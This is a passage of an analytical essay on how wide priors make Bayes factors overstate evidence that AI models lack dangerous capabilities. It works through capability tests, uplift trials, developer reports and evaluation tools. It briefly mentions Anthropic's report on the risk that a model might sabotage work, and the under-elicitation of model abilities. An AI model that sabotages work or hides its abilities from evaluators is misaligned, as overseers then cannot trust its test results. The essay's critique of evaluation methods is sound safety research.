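| Normal on log-odds, standard deviation 1,000 | 2.0 | 41 |

With no successes, widening the prior weakens the support for no capability. BF01 is about 35 at a standard deviation of 1 and falls towards 2 as the prior widens. With three successes in twenty, widening the prior reverses the conclusion. BF10 falls from 7.4 under the flat prior to 2.4 at a standard deviation of 10. With still wider priors, the Bayes factor comes to favour no capability, and does so strongly at a standard deviation of 1,000.

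Both columns have the same cause. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 100 looks like an admission of ignorance, but it puts about 94% of its weight on rates below 0.1% or above 99.9%, split equally between the two. In effect the evaluator has said that a capable model either almost never succeeds or almost always does. Ten failures fit the "almost never" half perfectly, so their marginal likelihood approaches ½ and BF01 approaches 2. Three successes in twenty fit neither half. Only a short stretch of the scale, around log-odds of −1.9, explains them well, and the weight on that stretch shrinks as the prior spreads. For a wide prior with standard deviation *t*, the marginal likelihood of *k* successes in *n* is approximately

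*n*/(*k*(*n* − *k*)) × 1/(*t*√(2π)),

as long as *k* is neither 0 nor *n*. For 3 of 20 this is 0.156/*t*, and BF01 passes 1 when *t* reaches about 24. Beyond that point BF01 grows in proportion to *t*, as it did for average scores. Centring the prior on the 2% floor instead of on 50% would make almost no difference.

So the ceiling depends on evaluators putting a vague prior on the success rate itself. The distortion on the log-odds scale is also worst for middling results, which most need careful interpretation. A model that succeeds in 15% of its attempts at a serious attack is dangerous, yet a developer could report "strong evidence" that it has no capability. Few evaluators would choose a standard deviation of 1,000 after seeing which success rates it implies, but they might well choose it without checking, because such priors have little effect on estimates. For 3 successes in 20 attempts,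 all three log-odds priors in the table give an estimated rate of about 15%, with a 95% interval from roughly 3% to 33%.

No scale makes a flat prior neutral. A flat prior on the success rate becomes a bell-like curve on the log-odds scale, centred on zero, with 90% of its weight on rates between 5% and 95%. Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021), in *A Puzzle of Proportions*, found that the choice of scale can matter a great deal when researchers compare two groups, as in an uplift trial. They examined two popular tests. One, essentially Jeffreys's test of 1935, puts independent flat priors on the two groups' success rates. The other puts normal priors with a standard deviation of 1 on the groups' average log-odds and on the difference between their log-odds.

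Suppose nobody succeeds in either group of 100 people. In the first test, the probability of this result is 1/201 if the groups share one success rate and (1/101)² if each has its own. BF01 is therefore 50.75, which is very strong evidence of no difference. In the second test, BF01 is 1.40, which is almost no evidence. When half of each group succeeds, the two figures are much closer, at 5.70 and 3.67.

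The gap at zero arises because the tests imply different expectations for the second group once the first group's results are known. If the first group's rate is near zero, an independent flat prior still makes every rate equally likely for the second, with an average of 50%. Another zero would then be very surprising unless the groups share a rate. On the log-odds scale, a moderate difference between two low rates is small in percentage points (5% against 10%, for example), so a second count near zero is unsurprising under either hypothesis.

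Dablander and colleagues applied both tests to 39 null results from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Both favoured "no difference" in every case, but the median BF01 was 12.30 with flat priors and 4.79 with the log-odds priors. The tests gave opposite results for a large trial of aspirin, in which 26 of 11,034 people taking a placebo had fatal heart attacks, compared with 10 of 11,037 taking aspirin. The flat priors gave strong evidence that aspirin made no difference (BF01 = 19.78), while the log-odds priors gave moderate evidence that it did (BF10 = 5.36).

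Dablander and colleagues recommend the log-odds test as the default, and their argument is persuasive for hazardous tasks. Novices rarely succeed at such tasks with or without AI, and independent flat priors most exaggerate the evidence for no difference when success rates are low. They also give a useful warning about the common practice of checking a Bayes factor by varying the width of the prior. For the studies with very low rates, no reasonable adjustment within the flat-prior family made the two tests agree, and the disagreement became visible only when they changed the scale.

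### Cautious in estimation, lenient in testing

Flat priors have a good reputation in AI evaluation, and they deserve it for estimation. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) uses them to estimate and rank models' success rates from small numbers of attempts. Ordinary formulas break down with so few attempts. After 0 successes in 10, the observed rate and its standard error are both zero, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains. With a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, the expected rate after *k* successes in *n* attempts is (*k* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*). The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), therefore gives 1/12, or 8.3%, after ten failures. An evaluator who wants to avoid underestimating a dangerous model may find that reassuring.

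The same prior has the opposite tendency when the comparison is with a rate of zero. Suppose a model has failed ten times and will make another 990 attempts. What is the chance that at least one succeeds?

| Prior on the rate | Expected rate, if capable | Chance of a success, if capable | Chance of a success, starting from even odds that the rate is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8.3% | 99% | 8% |
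| Beta(1, 9) | 5.0% | 98% | 32% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.9% | 90% | 43% |

The flat prior gives the most alarming answers in the two middle columns and the least alarming in the last. When ten failures make a rate of 50% or 90% implausible, the weight on those rates moves in estimation to lower rates that are still above zero, but in a test much of it moves to zero. The more prior weight evaluators place on high rates, the more a run of failures lowers the probability that there is any capability.

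The philosopher C. D. Broad noticed the estimation side of this in 1918. With a flat prior and no extra probability on a general law, a sample of *m* cases that all obey the law gives a probability of only (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1) that all *n* cases do. If the first 10 of 1,000 attempts fail, the probability that all 1,000 fail is 11/1,001, or 1.1%, the complement of the 99% in the table. Jeffreys thought this "preposterous", since it meant that nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples. Wrinch and Jeffreys tried to repair it by giving the law a definite probability of its own, and Etz and Wagenmakers trace the Bayes factor back to that attempt. The repair is plainly right for apple trees, but Broad's result looks less preposterous for a large AI model that has failed ten times at a hacking task.

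Evaluators who want a less vague prior than the flat one could base it on earlier tests. Hariri and colleagues suggest using an older version's results as the prior for a newer one. If the older model failed all ten attempts, a flat prior becomes Beta(1, 11), and ten failures in ten attempts by the new model then give a BF01 of 1.9 instead of 11.

But AI models can improve abruptly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while both Astra models solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts. Under a prior built from ten failures by a predecessor, the probability of that result would have been about 1 in 1.4 million, compared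 with 1 in 13 under a flat prior. The borrowed prior would have been a terrible forecast, but it would not have changed the verdict. With that prior, 12 successes in 12 attempts would still favour capability over a floor rate of 2% by a factor of more than 100 trillion.

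## Is this a bias, and how large can it be?

A test is biased if it favours one answer before anyone has collected the data. Michael Evans, a statistician at the University of Toronto, measures this bias with two probabilities that evaluators can calculate in advance. *Measuring and Controlling Bias for Some Bayesian Inferences* (Evans and Guo, 2019) starts from the rule that data are evidence for a hypothesis if they raise its probability. Under this rule, data are evidence for a null hypothesis if BF01 is above 1.

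*Bias against the null* is the probability that a test fails to produce evidence for the null when the null is true. *Bias in favour of the null* is the probability that it fails to produce evidence against the null when the null is false by an amount that matters. The application determines what amount matters, and Evans and Guo warn against choosing the amount to make the bias look small. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (Evans, 2024) compares the two biases to the error rates of an ordinary significance test. Bias against the null corresponds to a false alarm, and bias in favour corresponds to a miss, which in a dangerous-capability test means overlooking a real ability.

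Evans and Guo's main example has the same form as the trial in which novices planned laboratory procedures with and without a model's help. The differences in score have a standard deviation of 1 point and the prior on the average uplift has a width *t* of 1. If the smallest uplift that matters is 0.5 points, their figures are:

| Participants | Bias against "no uplift" | Bias in favour of "no uplift" |
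|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.3% | 63.1% |
| 10 | 10.4% | 51.6% |
| 20 | 7.4% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 3.1% | 0.2% |

In small trials the bias in favour of the null is far larger. Evans and Guo conclude that supporting a null takes a much more demanding study than finding evidence against it. A developer trying to show that a model gives no uplift therefore needs a more demanding study than someone trying to show that it does.

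These figures all use the same prior. Evans and Guo show that as the prior widens without limit, the bias against the null tends to 0 and the bias in favour tends to 1. The earlier formula for BF01 shows how quickly this happens. With a standard deviation of 1 point, BF01 equals 1 when

*z*² = (1 + 1/(*n t*²)) × ln(1 + *n t*²).

For 20 participants and *t* = 1, the cut-off is 1.79 standard errors. A true uplift of 0.5 points lies 2.24 standard errors from zero, and chance brings the observed average below the cut-off 33% of the time, as in the table above. Wider priors raise the cut-off:

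| Prior width *t* | Cut-off in standard errors | Bias against "no uplift" | Bias in favour of "no uplift" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 7% | 33% |
| 10 | 2.76 | 0.6% | 70% |
| 100 | 3.49 | 0.05% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 4.10 | 0.004% | 97% |

Evans (2019), in *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning*, says that an analyst can choose a prior that makes the result a foregone conclusion, and the last rows of the table come close to this.

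Evans would settle the prior first and then choose a sample large enough to make both biases small, rather than adjust the prior until the bias looks acceptable. He thinks a prior should express what people know about the subject, and a change that reduces one bias usually increases the other. His approach requires fewer extra participants than the table might suggest. A trial with 68 participants brings the bias in favour back down to 32% when *t* = 100, so a prior 100 times as wide requires about 3.4 times as many people. Still, few developers would want to more than triple the number of participants in an eight-week laboratory trial to make up for a careless prior.

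### How often would a capable model pass?

Now suppose evaluators give a no-capability verdict whenever BF01 is at least 10, using a null of zero and a flat prior on the success rate. After *n* failures BF01 is *n* + 1, and after a single success it is zero. The rule therefore amounts to running the model at least nine times and clearing it if it never succeeds. A model with success rate *p* gets the verdict with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*:

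| True success rate | Cleared after 10 runs (BF01 = 11) | Cleared after 100 runs (BF01 = 101) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 30% | 3% | practically never |

The ten-run test finds no capability more than a third of the time when a model's true success rate is one in ten. The hundred-run test nearly always detects capability at that rate, but when the true rate is one in a hundred, it finds no capability 37% of the time, with a Bayes factor of 101 in favour of that finding.

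For any large *n*, a model with a success rate of 1/*n* has about a 37% (1/*e*) chance of failing *n* times in a row. After a thousand failures BF01 would be 1,001, yet a model with a true success rate of one in a thousand would produce that result 37% of the time. As *n* grows, the Bayes factor rises, but the test gets no better at detecting the weakest ability it could plausibly detect.

In Evans's terms, the bias against the null is zero here, because a model that cannot succeed always fails, so this rule's only possible error is to miss a capability. An unbroken run of failures favours the null under any prior, but the prior affects how soon the evidence counts as strong. Under a Beta(1, *b*) prior, BF01 reaches 10 after 9*b* failures, which is 9 runs for the flat prior, 81 for Beta(1, 9) and 891 for Beta(1, 99). A model with a 10% success rate fails all 9 runs 39% of the time and all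 81 runs 0.02% of the time. The flat prior leads to false verdicts mainly because it lets evaluators stop so early.

### The case for the Bayes factor

The Bayes factor gives evaluators the right answer if they believe their prior, so these errors don't mean that anybody has miscalculated. Suppose evaluators test 2,000 models ten times each. Half have a success rate of zero, and the other half have rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the flat prior assumes. All 1,000 incapable models fail every run, and so do about 91 of the capable ones. Of the 1,091 no-capability verdicts, 8% are wrong, which is what a BF01 of 11 implies for someone who starts from even odds.

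It goes wrong when the prior is a poor description of capable models:

| Actual success rates of the 1,000 capable models | Capable models cleared | Share of no-capability verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 91 | 8% |
| Beta(1, 9), averaging 10% | 474 | 32% |
| Beta(1, 99), averaging 1% | 908 | 48% |

Evaluators who used the flat prior would report a BF01 of 11 in all three cases. Even in the first case, the errors are concentrated among the weaker models. The test clears 62 of the 100 models with success rates below 10%, but only 29 of the other 900.

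It is hard to judge which row is closest to reality. The successes on simulated networks described earlier ranged from 3 in 10 attempts to 12 in 12, but these counts are weak evidence for a wide spread because they come only from models that succeeded at least once. A model with a 1% success rate would usually score 0 of 10 and look the same as an incapable one.

Defenders of the Bayes factor also argue that vague predictions deserve a penalty, because someone who predicts zero successes should get more credit for a zero than someone who says that any number from 0 to 10 is equally likely. This is a good argument when the hypothesis itself is vague, as with a scientific theory that could accommodate almost any result. In a capability test, however, a capable model has a particular success rate, and the prediction is usually vague because the evaluators don't know that rate. The penalty then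 has the odd effect that evaluators who know less about dangerous models can get stronger evidence of safety from the same ten failures, as the earlier comparison of Beta priors showed.

A further defence is that the comparison with p-values makes Bayes factors look worse than they are. Cousins notes that the two methods calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect their numbers to agree. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, argue that p-values exaggerate the evidence against a null. They imagine an astronomer looking back through many old tests, in half of which the null turned out to be true. Among the results that were only just significant at the 5% level, the null would have been true at least 22% of the time.

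Some of the gap between a small p-value and a more conservative Bayes factor is justified. In the trial with 100 novices, the p-value was 0.012, but with even prior odds, the normal prior most favourable to uplift still leaves a 15% probability of no uplift. Berger and Sellke's argument can explain why that figure is higher than many readers of p-values would expect, but not why it rises to 98% when *t* is 100. Berger and Sellke call the choice of scale for the prior "particularly troubling".

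### Objections

Robert takes the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox as a further reason to prohibit improper priors in tests of a point null. That is sound advice, but it wouldn't have prevented the BF01 of 44 for the novices or the 41 for three successes in 20 attempts, since both came from proper priors, which can still be absurdly wide.

Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, objects to letting analysts choose the width at all. He calls the width at which BF01 passes 1 a "flip point", which was about 2.3 points for the novices, and proves that one exists for any average more than one standard error from zero. In his main example, 50 observations give an average two standard errors from zero. An analyst with a prior width of 0.8 gets a BF01 of 0.83, and a colleague with a width of 1.5 gets 1.47. Lovric considers this worse than ordinary sensitivity to the prior, because the two analysts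 disagree about which hypothesis the evidence favours. *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010) had already observed that, after Bartlett's correction to Lindley, two Bayesians could strongly disagree.

Both Bayes factors in this example are close to 1, so neither analyst has much evidence. Lovric's larger example is more worrying. With 5,000 observations and a p-value of 0.05, BF01 is 0.62 for a prior width of 0.05 and 20.7 for a width of 2. Under a rule that requires a BF01 of at least 10, only the analyst with the wider prior would conclude that there is no capability.

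The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) argues in *Severe Testing* that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. A Bayes factor doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the probability of the data that actually occurred. Mayo adds that giving a point null a large share of the prior and spreading the rest over a wide range can make a test very likely to miss small effects.

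Her standard, applied to ten failures, gives the conventional upper bound of 26% on the success rate. The failures are good evidence that the rate is below 26% but poor evidence that it is below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would probably also have failed all ten times. A BF01 of 11 does not show this distinction.

Mayo is responding to Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who accept that a Bayes factor is the same whether or not the test was severe. Many Bayesians consider this a virtue, because they think evidence should not depend on results that could have occurred but didn't. The statistician Richard Royall, whom Mayo also quotes, thought the chance of misleading evidence matters when researchers plan a study but not when they interpret its results.

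Royall's position may be reasonable for a scientist summarising one experiment. A no-capability verdict is different because evaluators apply the same rule to one model after another, and its miss rate determines how many dangerous models they clear. Mayo is right to want that rate reported. However, no method can reliably detect a 1% success rate in ten runs. Evaluators using a significance test would usually miss it too, but they would report ten failures as a failure to reject the null, not as strong evidence for it. Evans accommodates both views by using Bayesian methods to interpret the data and error rates to judge whether to trust the study.

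A Bayes factor can also favour a null that fits the data badly. In *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019), the psychologist Michael Smithson compares a rate of exactly 50% with a flat prior over all rates, using data with 524 successes in 985 trials (53.2%). The Bayes factor for the null (BF01) is 3.3, moderate evidence for 50%. But any specific rate between about 51.0% and 55.3% predicts the data more than three times as well as 50% does. The Bayes factor favours 50% only because the flat prior puts most of its weight on rates that fit even worse.

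The same thing happens with 3 successes in 20 attempts and a floor rate of 2%. That result has a probability of 0.65% at the floor rate and 24% at a rate of 15%, so it is about 38 times as likely at 15%. Yet the Bayes factor clearly favoured the floor rate over the alternative with the widest log-odds prior. Smithson's objection does not apply to ten failures and a null of zero, because no rate fits those data better than zero. The problem in that case is that other rates, such as 1%, fit almost as well.

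Evans suggests a check that would expose a badly fitting null. Evaluators use the alternative's prior to calculate the posterior probability that the true value is no better supported by the data than the null value is. As the prior widens, this probability approaches the ordinary p-value. For the 100 novices with *t* = 100, it is about 1%. The evaluators would report a BF01 of 44 for no uplift alongside a probability of about 99% that the true uplift is a value better supported by the data than zero is. Reporting both figures should keep readers from taking the Bayes factor as proof that the model is harmless.

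### The cost of vagueness in extra runs

More data can overcome a vague prior, and the number of extra runs depends on how far the true success rate is from the floor. Suppose the true rate is 15% and the floor is 2%. Each success is 0.15/0.02 = 7.5 times as probable at the true rate as at the floor, while each failure is 0.85/0.98 = 0.87 times as probable. On average, one run adds

0.15 × ln(7.5) + 0.85 × ln(0.87) ≈ 0.18

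to the natural logarithm of BF10. Once a log-odds prior is wide, making it ten times wider divides BF10 by ten, which subtracts 2.3 from the logarithm. About 13 more runs make up for it (2.3/0.18).

Here are the Bayes factors in favour of capability if the model keeps succeeding in 15% of its attempts:

| Standard deviation of the log-odds prior | 3 of 20 | 6 of 40 | 9 of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 62 | 1,900 |
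| 100 | 0.24 | 6.3 | 193 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.63 | 19 |

After 20 runs, the Bayes factors under two of the three priors favour no capability. After 60 runs, the Bayes factors under all three give strong evidence of capability. Doing 40 more runs could therefore overcome the effect of even the least reasonable prior in the table.

When an ability is only slightly above the floor, a wider prior is much harder to offset with more runs. With a true rate of 5% and the same floor, each run adds only 0.016 on average, so it takes about 141 more runs to make up for a tenfold widening of the prior. Automated attempts at a short task may be cheap enough to repeat that many times, but a 32-step network attack or a trial with human participants probably isn't.

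When the null is a success rate of exactly zero, a single success refutes it, so extra runs help by giving a capable model more chances to succeed. They don't help if under-elicitation keeps the success rate at zero, because each failure would raise BF01 further.

### When "capable" is the sharper hypothesis

Bayes factors penalise whichever hypothesis makes the wider range of predictions. In the examples above, this favours "no capability" because it specifies a single success rate. Evaluators could reverse the effect by giving "no capability" the wider range instead.

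Suppose human experts complete a hazardous task half the time, and evaluators want to know whether a model matches them. They define "matches experts" as a success rate of exactly 50%, and "falls short of experts" as any rate below 50%, with all such rates equally likely. The model succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts.

If the success rate is 50%, the probability of 8 successes is 125,970/2^20 = 0.120. Averaged over the rates below 50%, it is 0.077. The data therefore favour the *capable* hypothesis by about 1.6 to 1, although the model succeeded in only 40% of trials. The data would favour a specific rate of 40% over 50% by 1.5 to 1. But the hypothesis that the rate is below 50% also includes rates such as 5% and 10%, which lower the average because they make 8 successes extremely unlikely.

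If the model's true success rate is 40%, the vague prior leads to a false alarm with 20 attempts rather than a missed danger. The evidence from 20 attempts is weak, and more data would correct the error. With 80 successes in 200 attempts, the Bayes factor favours "falls short" by about 10 to 1.

Evaluators rarely set up a test this way, because zero, or the floor rate, is an obvious success rate to assume for a model that lacks an ability, while no single rate is as obvious for a dangerous model. The capability hypothesis therefore normally gets the wide prior and the penalty that comes with it.

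## Do real dangerous-capability tests use Bayes factors?

Real dangerous-capability tests don't appear to use Bayes factors. A search of system cards and safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and of the AI Security Institute's publications, found no verdict on a dangerous capability that rests on one. A system card is a developer's account of a new model's abilities and risks. Companies may run analyses that they don't publish, but in the reasoning they do publish, staff weigh several kinds of test and make a judgement. The Bayes factor of 11 for ten failures on The Last Ones is hypothetical, since the AI Security Institute reported the failures without calculating a Bayes factor.

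### Verdicts by judgement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which abilities should trigger stronger safeguards. In early 2026 one of these was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

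Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In version 3.0, it commits to publishing Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. In April it clarified that the threshold for AI research is a doubling of the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would take one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In May it revised the threshold for producing novel chemical or biological weapons to match more closely the threat it is concerned about.

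Later in 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the higher of its two chemical and biological thresholds, which concerns novel weapons. Formal tests didn't settle the question, so the company also used adversarial testing by experts, uplift trials, tabletop exercises and surveys. Most reviewers thought the model could do most of the steps, with narrow gaps. Some rated it a knowledgeable specialist, but none rated it a world-leading expert. Anthropic concluded that the model made too many hard-to-catch mistakes to replace top human talent. It was not very confident of this, and applied strong biological safeguards anyway.

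It would be hard to calculate a Bayes factor for a verdict like that. Evaluators can calculate the probability of ten failures if the success rate is 5%, but nobody has a formula for the probability that a reviewer calls a model a "knowledgeable specialist" if it could replace a leading virologist. Without such probabilities there is no marginal likelihood and no prior to widen, so the Bartlett effect can't occur in its mathematical form. An informal version is conceivable, because reviewers with no clear idea of what a dangerous model would do might not see any result as strong evidence of one. Outsiders also can't redo a judgement with a different prior, as they can with a Bayes factor.

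### What a published zero counts

Some of the individual tests behind these judgements produce zeros, and anyone could calculate a Bayes factor from them. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, examined how eight developers report such results. Singh prioritised each developer's earliest document since January 2025 that reported a count and a zero or near-zero outcome, so the audit can't show how common such results are. All the selected documents date from 2025.

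Three of the selected results include a count, but of different things. OpenAI reported that o3-mini succeeded in 0 of 10 runs at a single task. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 0 of 4 reverse-engineering tasks, where one success in 30 attempts would have counted as solving a task. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 0 of 13 hacking challenges, with between 5 and 30 attempts at each depending on its complexity.

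The table shows what a Bayes factor would make of these zeros, with a null of exactly zero and flat priors:

| Result | BF01, counting each task once | BF01, counting attempts, one shared rate | BF01, counting attempts, separate rate for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, 0 of 10 runs | does not apply | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0 of 4 tasks | 5 | 121 | 923,521 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0 of 13 challenges | 14 | 66 to 391 | at least 13 billion |

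For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Bayes factor depends on whether the data are counted as 4 failures or 120, and on whether failing one task is evidence about the next. The evidence can therefore look moderate or overwhelming with the same test and the same shape of prior. A conventional 95% upper bound on the success rate is less dramatic. It is 2.5% if all 120 attempts share one success rate, and 9.5% for a single task with 30 failures. Singh warns against treating counts of tasks or attempts like these as counts of independent trials.

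Four other selected claims had no denominator. Amazon stated that Nova Premier stayed within its safety thresholds, xAI that Grok 4 performed below professional level, and Meta that Llama 4 enabled no plausible catastrophic risk. Microsoft gave a 0% "defect rate" for Phi-4-Mini on self-harm. (The companies may give denominators elsewhere. For the eighth developer, Mistral, the audit found no qualifying document.)

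Microsoft's figure measures harmful output rather than a dangerous capability, but it shows a problem with rounded percentages. If a company rounds to whole numbers, 0% could mean 0 failures in 1,000 or 4 in 1,000. Under a flat prior, the first result gives a BF01 of 1,001 in favour of a rate of exactly zero, while the second rules out a rate of zero.

Readers also can't tell from a denominator how hard the testers tried. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low.

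### Bayesian tools that estimate rates

Evaluators' main Bayesian tools estimate success rates. The AI Security Institute's HiBayES is a software package for analysing layered test results, with repeated attempts at each question, questions within benchmarks, and benchmarks within domains such as coding. It estimates the rates at every level together, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark also lowers the estimate for another (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, *HiBayES*, 2025). This helps when a test has fewer than 20 results, which is common when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

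The first example in HiBayES uses a normal prior for a model's average log-odds of success, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. This puts 95% of the weight on average success rates between 12% and 88%. Further priors allow coding and reasoning to differ. HiBayES estimated from several thousand answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 47% of the time on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%).

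Luettgau and colleagues think a flat prior is often unreasonable, because evaluators usually know something about a model's predecessors or a test's difficulty. They recommend using mildly informative priors, and checking a prior by simulating results from it and seeing whether those results are plausible. They also object to comparing a single score with a fixed safety threshold. If the threshold is 25%, it would be odd to call a model that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% dangerous. HiBayES instead gives an interval for the true rate, which evaluators can compare with the threshold. This involves no point null, so the Bartlett effect doesn't arise.

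HiBayES can also compare statistical models. In an example from the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement, a model that accounted for reasoning effort explained results on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, better than a null model. The comparison used the Widely Applicable Information Criterion (WAIC), which scores how well a fitted model predicts the data and subtracts a penalty for flexibility. A Bayes factor averages the likelihood over the prior, but WAIC averages it over the posterior, which a very wide prior hardly affects.

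In the trial with 100 novices, widening the prior from 1 to 100 raised BF01 from 0.46 to 44. But WAIC favours the uplift model over the null by 2.1 in log predictive probability at both widths, assuming that individual scores varied exactly as much as expected.

Although WAIC is stable, it can't provide the strong evidence of absence that makes Bayes factors attractive to a developer. If the average uplift had been exactly zero, WAIC would have favoured the null by only about 1, even with a million novices.

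A prior that works well in HiBayES could mislead if someone reused it for a Bayes factor. The normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 suits a benchmark with middling scores, but for ten failures it gives the BF01 of about 35 mentioned earlier. The flat prior gives only 11 because it puts more weight on low success rates.

One part of HiBayES does resemble a test of a null. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two AI models perform equally well if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose an older model succeeds in 4 of 200 attempts at an attack, and a new one fails all five of its attempts. With separate flat priors, the intervals are roughly 1% to 5% for the older model and 0 to 39% for the new one. The rule treats the two as equivalent, although the new model's true success rate might be a third. The cause is a shortage of data, not a wide prior,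 but here too uncertainty favours a finding of "no difference". Evaluators should not rely on this rule to show that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one.

Hierarchical models of this kind are well established in other sciences but remain largely absent from AI evaluation, according to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*. Two further uses of statistical models are also for measurement. The AI Security Institute has published Bayesian models for checking automated graders, and Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues apply statistical modelling to benchmark accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST.

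### Choosing the next test

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another Bayesian method, which decides which prompt to run next. The method gives each prompt's success rate its own Beta prior and updates it after every run. It then calculates how many prompts are likely to have a rate above some threshold, and runs the prompt whose result should most reduce the uncertainty about that number. On two benchmarks for AI agents, it needed 43–44% fewer runs than spreading them evenly across prompts. One of the paper's four benchmarks measures refusals of harmful requests, but none tests a hazardous ability.

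This method also estimates rates instead of testing a point null. A Beta prior gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero, so failures can make a low rate more likely but can never show that it is zero. The priors can also favour a finding of capability. Suppose a model fails all five attempts at each of 100 hazardous prompts. With a separate flat prior for each prompt, the probability that a given rate exceeds 5% is 0.95^6, or 74%. The expected number of prompts with success rates above 5% is therefore about 74, even after 500 failures.

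A Bayes factor with the same priors would give the opposite extreme result. Each prompt would contribute a BF01 of 6, so 100 prompts would give 6^100, or about 10^78, in favour of no capability at all. Both results are absurd, and both come from treating similar prompts as unrelated, which Kher and colleagues assume as a practical starting point.

### A wide prior in a published AI study

Bayes factors are used in research on how AI affects people, and one such study shows the Bartlett effect in real data. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. They wanted evidence that certain changes made no difference, so their question has the same form as "does this model give uplift?", although the study was not a dangerous-capability test.

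In the first experiment, 1,290 American adults rated their belief in a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model, and rated it again. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on average. Other versions each changed one feature. In "Just the Facts", for example, the AI was told to inform people rather than persuade them, and belief fell by 11.6 points. After adjusting for initial belief, the estimated difference from the standard version was 0.55 points, with a 95% interval from −3.73 to 4.88.

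The null was a difference of exactly zero. Under the alternative, the difference had a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20 points. Costello and colleagues also tried 10 and 40:

| Change to the conversation or measurement | BF01, width 10 | BF01, width 20 | BF01, width 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI informs instead of persuading | 4.56 | 9.11 | 17.70 |
| Shorter replies | 2.11 | 4.33 | 8.53 |
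| Conversation framed as a debate | 4.56 | 8.71 | 17.44 |
| People told that the AI will try to persuade them | 3.52 | 6.47 | 13.37 |
| Belief summarised without specific evidence | 2.55 | 5.27 | 10.06 |
| Belief rated before people elaborate on it | 4.68 | 8.79 | 18.08 |

Each doubling of the prior's width roughly doubles BF01. The researchers calculated it with a shortcut called the Savage–Dickey ratio, which divides the posterior's height at zero by the prior's height at zero. Doubling the width halves the prior's height there but hardly changes the posterior's. For the first row, the published estimate and interval imply a posterior height of about 0.176, and the prior's height at a width of 20 is 0.020, so the ratio is 8.8, close to the reported figure.

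Costello and colleagues note that the pattern doesn't depend on the width, since every figure in the table favours no difference. But the strength of the evidence does depend on it. On the usual verbal scale, two of the six results are only weak evidence at a width of 10, none is strong evidence at 10 or 20, and five are strong evidence at 40.

The only version that clearly worked less well required the AI to persuade people without facts or reasoned arguments. For that version, widening the prior weakened the evidence for a real difference, lowering the BF10 from 38.5 to 11.4 and then 9.33. The first drop is too large for the Bartlett effect alone. A normal approximation to the posterior gives a BF10 of about 24 at the middle width, not 11.4, probably because the posterior's height is hard to estimate so far from its centre.

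Even the middle width is large for this effect. The standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points, so a change that eliminated the effect would make a difference of about 11 points. A prior with a width of 20 puts 59% of its weight on differences larger than that, and a width of 40 puts 79% there. A width of 5, under which losing half the effect is quite plausible, would give a BF01 of about 2.4 for the first row.

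The study's other figures are more informative. The first comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least 6.2 points, or 57% of the standard effect, so "strong evidence of no difference" would have overstated the result. But the researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that the AI kept at least half its effect when it only informed people. That probability comes from the posterior, which barely changes when the prior widens.

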